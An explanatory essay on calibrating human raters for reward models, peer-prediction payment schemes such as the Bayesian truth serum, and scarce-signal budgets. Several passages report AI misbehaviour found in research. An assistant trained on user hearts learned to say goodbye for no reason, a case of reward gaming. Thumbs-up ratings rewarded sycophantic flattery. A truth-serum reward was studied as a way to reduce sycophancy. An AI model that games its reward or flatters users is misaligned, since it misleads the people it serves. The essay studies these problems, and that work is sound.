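Better score predictions matter to a developer mainly if they lead to a better language model. Raj reports one experiment with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training on the PEBS reward did not collapse and ended 2.16 points higher on a judge's reward.

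Raj reports this result in one sentence and doesn't explain how corrections for many people combine into a reward for one model. In theory, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answers training favours, and halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The corrected reward could therefore have done better only because its values were scaled down, which would keep the model closer to where it started. Training on the uncorrected reward with a stronger penalty would test this.

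In another experiment, Raj relabelled the preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points in a single run for Llama-3-8B and by an average of 12.90 points over seven runs for Mistral-7B.

These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting for individual raters. The corrected and uncorrected rewards rank the two answers a person compared in the same order, so if the new labels record only which answer scored higher, relabelling with the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels. The improvement would then come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's more consistent ones.

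### Hearts from product users

Reactions from ordinary users are far more plentiful than annotators' choices, but nobody asks those users to compare two answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a reply from the company's assistant would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a heart has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The reward model's input was the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, with no record of how often that user gave hearts.

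Such a rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 1 user in 100 gives hearts to 5 per cent of replies and everyone else gives them to 0.05 per cent. The overall rate is about 0.1 per cent, but half of the hearts come from 1 per cent of the users. A model trained on all the hearts together would learn a lot about what those users like to discuss.

The pooled model still predicted changes in the rate of hearts well, which was its main purpose. Over ten versions of the assistant, its average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes measured in experiments. The experiments assigned users to versions at random, which spreads heavy and light users of the heart button evenly across versions.

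Han and colleagues then used the predictions as one of three rewards in training, alongside helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent with a weight of 0.3. At the higher weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and the assistant sometimes said goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

Correcting for each user's baseline would probably not have prevented this. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If Ana and Ben both give hearts only to goodbyes, goodbyes will still score highest after dividing by how often each of them gives hearts.

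The training method also limits what a user baseline could do. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. If a user's generosity adds the same amount to all four scores, the same reply still scores best, just as a choice between two answers would stay the same. A baseline could still help indirectly if it kept the reward model from scoring replies on the tastes of frequent reactors instead of on quality.

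### When the topic predicts the thumb

Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between types that reward models could predict reactions from the type instead of the quality of the reply.

Suppose 90 per cent of reactions to role-play are positive, compared with 30 per cent for image generation, and each type gets half of the reactions. A model that predicts "positive" for all role-play and "negative" for all images will be right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about the quality of individual replies. Comparing each reaction with the usual rate for its type would remove this shortcut.

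Other rating habits depend on the point in the conversation. Users tended to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the models learned to prefer giving long answers over asking questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT. The comparison supports a warning that thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery, but it isn't evidence that differences between users caused the sycophancy.

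The team used predicted reactions only as extra scores when choosing which replies to include in the training data. It decided not to train on them directly with reinforcement learning.

No published study seems to have tested baselines for individual users on thumbs data. The closest work, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), estimates how likely users are to leave feedback on each topic and how likely that feedback is to be positive, with shrinkage between topics. Given prior information about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to click, its quality estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for plain averages. But the feedback was simulated, and the method corrects for differences between topics rather than between users.

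Accounting for personal baselines could change how researchers interpret existing findings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. These conversations got thumbs-up more often than the baseline. People may prefer such replies, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, but the people who have these conversations may also give more thumbs-up in general. Comparing each person's reactions with their own usual rate would help separate the two explanations.

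A good test would also need a control like the one in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which predicts each user's choices with settings fitted to that user, then with settings fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. The difference in accuracy measures how much it helps to use that user's own settings. A test on thumbs could swap users' baselines in the same way. Most people would react too rarely to give a precise baseline, but the heaviest reactors would stand out quickly. In the example above, they would average 5 hearts per 100 replies, compared with 0.05 for everyone else.

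### Error or opinion?

Whether a developer should correct a difference between annotators depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. Under "evidence", they help establish a fact or the views of a community. Under "authority", they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

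Coyne suggests which role suits which question. The last column applies this to disagreement between annotators.

| Question | Role | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | As error |
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | As departures from the designers' view |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Evidence about community views | As part of the answer |
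| Should the assistant take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | As votes |

When a question has a correct answer, such as a drug's dosage, it makes sense to estimate each annotator's consistency and give more weight to the reliable ones. The same calculation can do harm when the question is about taste. Suppose 70 annotators always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns that short answers win 70 per cent of the time. A model with consistency parameters can fit the data better by giving the 30 a negative consistency, as if they had mixed up the buttons. It then rates short answers as clearly better and treats the preferences of nearly a third of the annotators as mistakes rather than differences in taste.

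A rater's severity can also be an opinion. If Ben calls more jokes offensive than Ana does, he may object to more of them, and a developer who wants to know what share of the public objects should leave his ratings uncorrected. This is clearer if the developer asks raters whether the assistant should be able to tell the joke, because their answer is the opinion the developer wants.

Coyne argues that developers often mix annotators' roles. The designers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with the designers' own labels. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it would defeat the purpose if they were supposed to represent the public.

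Coyne recommends a separate annotation process for each quality, such as accuracy or offensiveness. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

Discarding contested labels may bring little benefit even when disagreement is mostly noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies for engagement. They trained one reward model only on the unanimous pairs and another on all the pairs, using one randomly chosen label for each. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was right 70.9 per cent of the time and the second 71.0 per cent. But this test leaves out every case where people's tastes differ, so it can't show how well either model serves people with minority tastes.

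PEBS shrinks its estimates most strongly towards the average for people with few ratings, and Raj warns that these people may disproportionately come from underrepresented groups. PEBS helped 71.9 per cent of raters and hurt 28.1 per cent. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual views matter to the decision.

Some labels don't reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that an annotator may have no preference until asked for one. Shifting or stretching an annotator's scores can correct for how they use the scale, but it can't help here because there is no underlying judgement to recover.

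A developer who wants to preserve disagreement among annotators can train several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds sets of reward models in which the share of models that prefer one answer to another matches the share of annotators who do. The method works without a record of who gave each label, but without that record it can't recover individual annotators' views. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A may be the same ones who prefer C, or the ones who prefer D, and the totals would be identical. Correcting for individual annotators therefore requires the developer to record who gave each label.

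## What happens when raters know that rare answers count for more?

Raters who know that rare answers bring more money or influence may change their answers. Payment schemes for raters are designed to keep them honest by comparing each rater's answers with someone else's. These schemes must account for how often two raters would agree by chance, as must measures of agreement between annotators.

### Agreement beyond chance

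Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information.

| | A says "statement" | A says "request" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B says "statement" | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B says "request" | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 remarks, but some of that is luck. Two common measures correct for it with the same formula:

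(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Cohen's kappa calculates the expected agreement from each rater's own base rates. This gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.348. Scott's pi assumes that both raters share the same base rates, estimated by pooling their answers. The pooled rates are 35 and 65 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and pi is 0.341.

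The choice between kappa and pi matters much more for Ana and Ben. They read the same 100 essays and perceive them identically, but she calls 2 "excellent" and he calls 40 "excellent", so they agree on 62. By kappa's formula, chance alone would produce 59.6 agreements, which gives a kappa of 0.06. By pi's formula, chance would produce 66.8, so pi is −0.15, meaning that they agree less than chance would predict. Pi counts the difference in their base rates as disagreement, while kappa partly adjusts for it. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of AI judges, explains that pi measures agreement beyond what chance would produce if the two raters were equivalent. That seems the right comparison when a developer wants an AI judge to replace a person. Neither measure shows that Ana and Ben would rank the essays in the same order.

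Agreement on a rare answer is stronger evidence that both raters responded to the item than agreement on a common one. Suppose each of two raters says "statement" 95 per cent of the time and "request" 5 per cent. If they answered independently, they would both say "statement" about 90 times in 100 and both say "request" once in 400. Now suppose they agree on "statement" 93 times in 100 and on "request" 3 times. Their agreement on "statement" is 1.03 times what chance would produce, and their agreement on "request" is 12 times.

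With base rates this uneven, two raters who agree on 90 per cent of items agree slightly less often than they would by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox, where kappa is low despite high agreement. James notes that some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more stable when one label dominates.

### Paying more for a rare match

The simplest payment scheme gives raters a fixed sum whenever they match a peer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this rewards raters for guessing the popular answer. Someone who recognizes a picture of an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because few others will know which kind it is.

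*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a scheme that divides the reward for a match on an answer by that answer's share of the crowd's ratings. If 10 per cent of the ratings are "excellent", a match on "excellent" earns 1 / 0.10 = 10 points, and a match on "not excellent" earns 1 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11 points.

If Ana thinks an essay is excellent, she might raise her estimate of the chance that a peer will call it "excellent" from 10 to 40 per cent. A match on "excellent" earns 10 points and a match on "not excellent" earns 1.11, so she expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 points from saying "excellent" and 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67 from saying "not excellent". She therefore does better by answering honestly. If every match earned 1 point, she would expect 0.4 points from "excellent" and 0.6 from "not excellent", and would do better to lie. A rater who hasn't read the essay expects 1 point from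 either answer, so the operator can subtract 1 point from every score to make guessing earn zero on average.

The 10 per cent here is the crowd's base rate, not Ana's, so a match on the word earns her and Ben the same 10 points. If the scheme used their own base rates of 2 and 40 per cent, a match would earn her 50 points and him 2.5, and she could keep her reward high by withholding the word. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) describes a version that estimates the crowd's base rate only from other people's answers to similar questions, so raters can't change how many points a match earns them.

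Even when peers are honest, honesty is a rater's best strategy only if her opinion raises the chance of a matching answer by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of any other answer. With two possible answers, this holds whenever raters' opinions are positively correlated, but it can fail on a longer scale. Suppose Ana thinks an essay is "very good", and this raises her estimate of the chance that a peer says "very good" from 30 to 45 per cent and the chance of "excellent" from 5 to 10 per cent. She expects 1.5 points from answering "very good" and 2 from answering "excellent", so she expects a higher score if she exaggerates.

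The published base rate must also be close to what raters believe. Suppose the recorded rate is 10 per cent, but raters know that the new essays come from a shortlist where 40 per cent are excellent. A rater who hasn't read an essay can then expect 4 points for calling it "excellent" and 0.67 for not doing so. All the raters might call everything "excellent" until the recorded rate rises enough to remove this advantage. Faltings and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the recorded shares still converge on the true ones. This is enough for estimating the share of excellent essays, but the ratings given in the meantime are useless for choosing between essays.

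### Subtracting the agreement that habits would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the raters' own base rates, as kappa does. Their scheme gives a rater 1 point for matching a peer on an item, then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them gave each answer on other items. If both call everything "excellent", they always match, but the expected agreement is also 1, so they score 0. Over many items, the average score is the numerator of kappa.

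This scheme also rewards rarity, though less visibly. Whenever Ana says "excellent", she also changes the amounts subtracted on her other essays. Once we include that effect, she gains 1 minus the peer's base rate if the peer agrees, and loses the peer's base rate if not. With a peer who says "excellent" 10 per cent of the time, a match on "excellent" is worth 0.90 points and a match on "not excellent" 0.10. Ana's own base rate doesn't affect these amounts, so she again gains nothing by using the word less often to make it rare.

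Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays better than honest effort. In an equilibrium, no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The proof requires yes-or-no answers, several similar items per rater, raters who do better than a coin toss when they try, and no collusion. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", they earn as much as they would by answering honestly.

The incentive is weak when one answer is very rare. If raters are right with probability p when they try, an honest rater's average payment per item is

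2 × (2p − 1)² × share of excellent items × share of other items.

Raters who are right 90 per cent of the time gain 0.32 points from careful reading if half of the essays are excellent, but only 0.025 if 2 per cent are. In the second case, the operator would have to multiply the payments by about 13 to make careful reading equally worthwhile.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) studies longer rating scales. The original proof extends to them if, whenever a rater holds one opinion, a peer is less likely than usual to give each of the other answers. Grades that students gave one another on a large online course platform didn't meet this condition, perhaps because someone who would give a 4 also expects more 5s than usual. The paper's alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, also rewards pairs of different answers that tend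 to occur together. No strategy beats honesty under this mechanism, but a larger number of dishonest strategies can tie with it than under the original.

None of this stops raters from coordinating on something easier to see than quality, a problem Shnayder and colleagues also discuss. In the earlier example, honest raters agree on 88 per cent of essays, compared with 82 per cent by chance, so they earn 0.06 points per essay. If 10 per cent of essays are over 5,000 words and all raters call exactly those "excellent", they agree on every essay and earn 0.18. One remedy is to check some ratings at random against a trusted judgement.

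*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups the peer truth serum, the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme and correlated agreement together because all three score raters by comparing their answers with a peer's.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, uses the crowd's predictions instead of its past answers. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The score for the answer is

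log (actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second term rewards raters for predicting the actual shares accurately.

An answer scores well when it is more common than the group predicted, not just because it is rare. Suppose the group predicts that 10 per cent will call an essay "excellent", and 20 per cent do. With natural logarithms, "excellent" scores log (0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69 and "not excellent" scores log (0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12. If only 5 per cent say "excellent", it scores −0.69, even though it is now rarer. Carvalho and Larson (2011) make the same point with a common answer in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*. An answer that half the group gives scores well if people predicted 25 per cent and badly if they predicted 75 per cent.

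Raters can expect to score best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If Ana finds an essay excellent, she will expect more "excellent" ratings than a reviewer who finds it dull, and will therefore think that the group as a whole underestimates how many there will be. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' theorem and expect one another to be honest. If everybody gives the same answer and predicts that they will, they all score zero. As in the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme, a group that swaps "yes" and "no" scores as well as an honest one.

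There is little evidence that such schemes make people more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, largely because respondents rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. Raters who don't understand the formula can't adjust their answers to it, either by being more honest or by gaming it.

### Training language models with a truth serum

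An AI model in training doesn't need to understand the formula, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the Bayesian truth serum to make language models less likely to change their answers to suit a user. The crowd was 64 responses from one model to the same true-or-false question, which included the user's opinion. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The reward depended only on these responses, so it didn't require the correct answers.

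The researchers then asked each model 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. For SmolLM3-3B, their main model, the share of answers that changed fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent, while its accuracy without one fell by 2 percentage points.

Three of the four other models barely improved or got slightly worse on this test under an ordinary prompt. The fourth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points, but only in a version that the researchers picked by hand using the correct answers. They did this because their automatic rule had chosen a version that answered identically with and without the opinion. The results were more consistent in five-turn conversations where the user kept pushing back. All five models held their position for longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

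On SmolLM3-3B, ordinary fine-tuning on examples with correct answers did slightly better than the truth serum, with 1 per cent of answers changed, and used about an eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore worth considering mainly where correct answers are scarce. It also rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it could preserve a false belief.

It isn't clear why the method works. The peer truth serum, which needs no predictions, reduced changed answers by 15 points. Two forms of a variant called the robust Bayesian truth serum produced no significant reduction, although its guarantee of honesty also covers small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the two successful schemes work because they reward rarer answers more, which the variant doesn't do. This can make it worthwhile to disagree with the user when most of the 64 responses agree. But larger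 rewards for rare answers can't explain why rewarding only accurate predictions, which gives the same reward whatever the answer, still reduced changed answers by 14 points.

Rewarding surprisingly common answers but not accurate predictions made the model settle on a single answer. Human raters would have to collude to do this, but training changes all 64 responses at once. Each experiment ran only once, on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

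### Saving a strong signal

The payment schemes above base their prices on other people's answers, but an editor who calibrates by rater uses each rater's own record, which the rater controls.

Suppose the editor weights each "excellent" by its surprisal under the rater's own base rate. Ana reads 100 essays and thinks 10 are excellent. The table shows what she gains by using the word more or less often.

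| Times Ana says "excellent" | Weight of each (bits) | Total weight (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.64 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 33.2 |
| 37 | 1.43 | 53.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ana thinks 10 essays are excellent, but answering honestly doesn't give her the most influence. If she wants one particular essay to win, she can double the weight of "excellent" by saying it only once. To have as much influence as possible over the whole pile, she would have to say it 37 times, including for 27 essays she doesn't think are excellent.

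The extra weight is fair if she saves the word for the best essay. If she judges quality exactly and quality is normally distributed, the top 1 per cent of essays average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the top 10 per cent. But the editor can no longer tell the other nine excellent essays from ordinary ones, and the average information in her ratings falls from 0.47 to 0.08 bits. It is worse if she saves the word for a friend's essay, because her strictness elsewhere then adds weight to a rating unrelated to quality.

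Ana can even raise the weight of her "excellent" without withholding any praise. If she calls 10 of 100 essays "excellent" and then rates 900 obviously weak submissions "not excellent", her base rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and each "excellent" counts twice as much. On an app where users choose what to rate, this might take an afternoon. Counting only items that the platform assigned would prevent it. Using the crowd's base rate would too, but it would give Ana's "excellent" the same weight as Ben's, which is the problem that calibration by rater is supposed to solve.

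### Giving everyone the same number of strong signals

Another option is to give every rater the same small budget of strong signals. Nobody can then make their own signals rarer than other people's, and using one on a weak item leaves one fewer for a good item. Most of the evidence on such budgets comes from markets where people signal interest, not quality.

Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let new economists on the job market signal special interest to up to two employers. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010), by the committee behind the scheme, presents survey evidence that it helped candidates and employers find each other. But candidates choose which employers to signal, so they may pick ones that would have interviewed them anyway.

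*Propose with a Rose?* (Lee and Niederle, 2015) gives stronger evidence from an experiment on a Korean dating site, where participants could attach a virtual rose to a few of their proposals. Most had two roses, and some had eight. Proposals with a rose were substantially more likely to be accepted, mainly when the recipient was less sought-after than the sender and so might otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. People with eight roses also had more proposals accepted than people with two, which suggests that the roses themselves helped.

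Medical residency programmes in the United States receive far more applications than they can read closely. In the 2020–21 season, each applicant in ear, nose and throat surgery could signal special interest in five programmes. Pletcher and colleagues (2022) found that applicants got interview offers from 58 per cent of the programmes they signalled and 14 per cent of the others. Much of that gap could reflect which programmes applicants chose to signal, so the researchers also asked applicants which programme they would have signalled next. Those programmes offered interviews 23 per cent of the time, far less often than the programmes that received signals.

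These results show that recipients take scarce signals seriously. They are weaker evidence that a budget would make ratings more accurate, because a reviewer who wastes a signal loses nothing personally, whereas a job candidate may lose an interview. The size of the budget also matters. If an applicant can signal 30 of 40 programmes, a signal means little, and the other ten may conclude that the applicant doesn't want them.

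A budget also works only if raters have about the same number of excellent items to report. Suppose Ben reads a shortlist with 40 excellent essays, Cal reads an ordinary pile with 2, and each has five signals. Ben has to leave 35 excellent essays unmarked, while Cal has three signals left over and may use them on essays that aren't excellent. An excellent essay has a 1 in 8 chance of getting a signal from Ben but is certain to get one from Cal. An editor who counts signals would therefore penalize essays for being on the shortlist, as standardizing each reviewer's scores would.

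Assigning essays at random makes reviewers' piles equal on average, but small piles still differ by chance. If 10 per cent of essays are excellent and each reviewer reads 20, the average reviewer gets two excellent essays, which matches a budget of two signals. But about 39 per cent of reviewers will get fewer than two, and 32 per cent will get more.

Letting reviewers leave signals unused helps those who get mostly weak essays. Reviewers with many strong essays need another way to praise the good ones left over when their signals run out, such as an ordinary score for every essay. But those scores bring back the differences in how reviewers use the scale, which the budget avoided.
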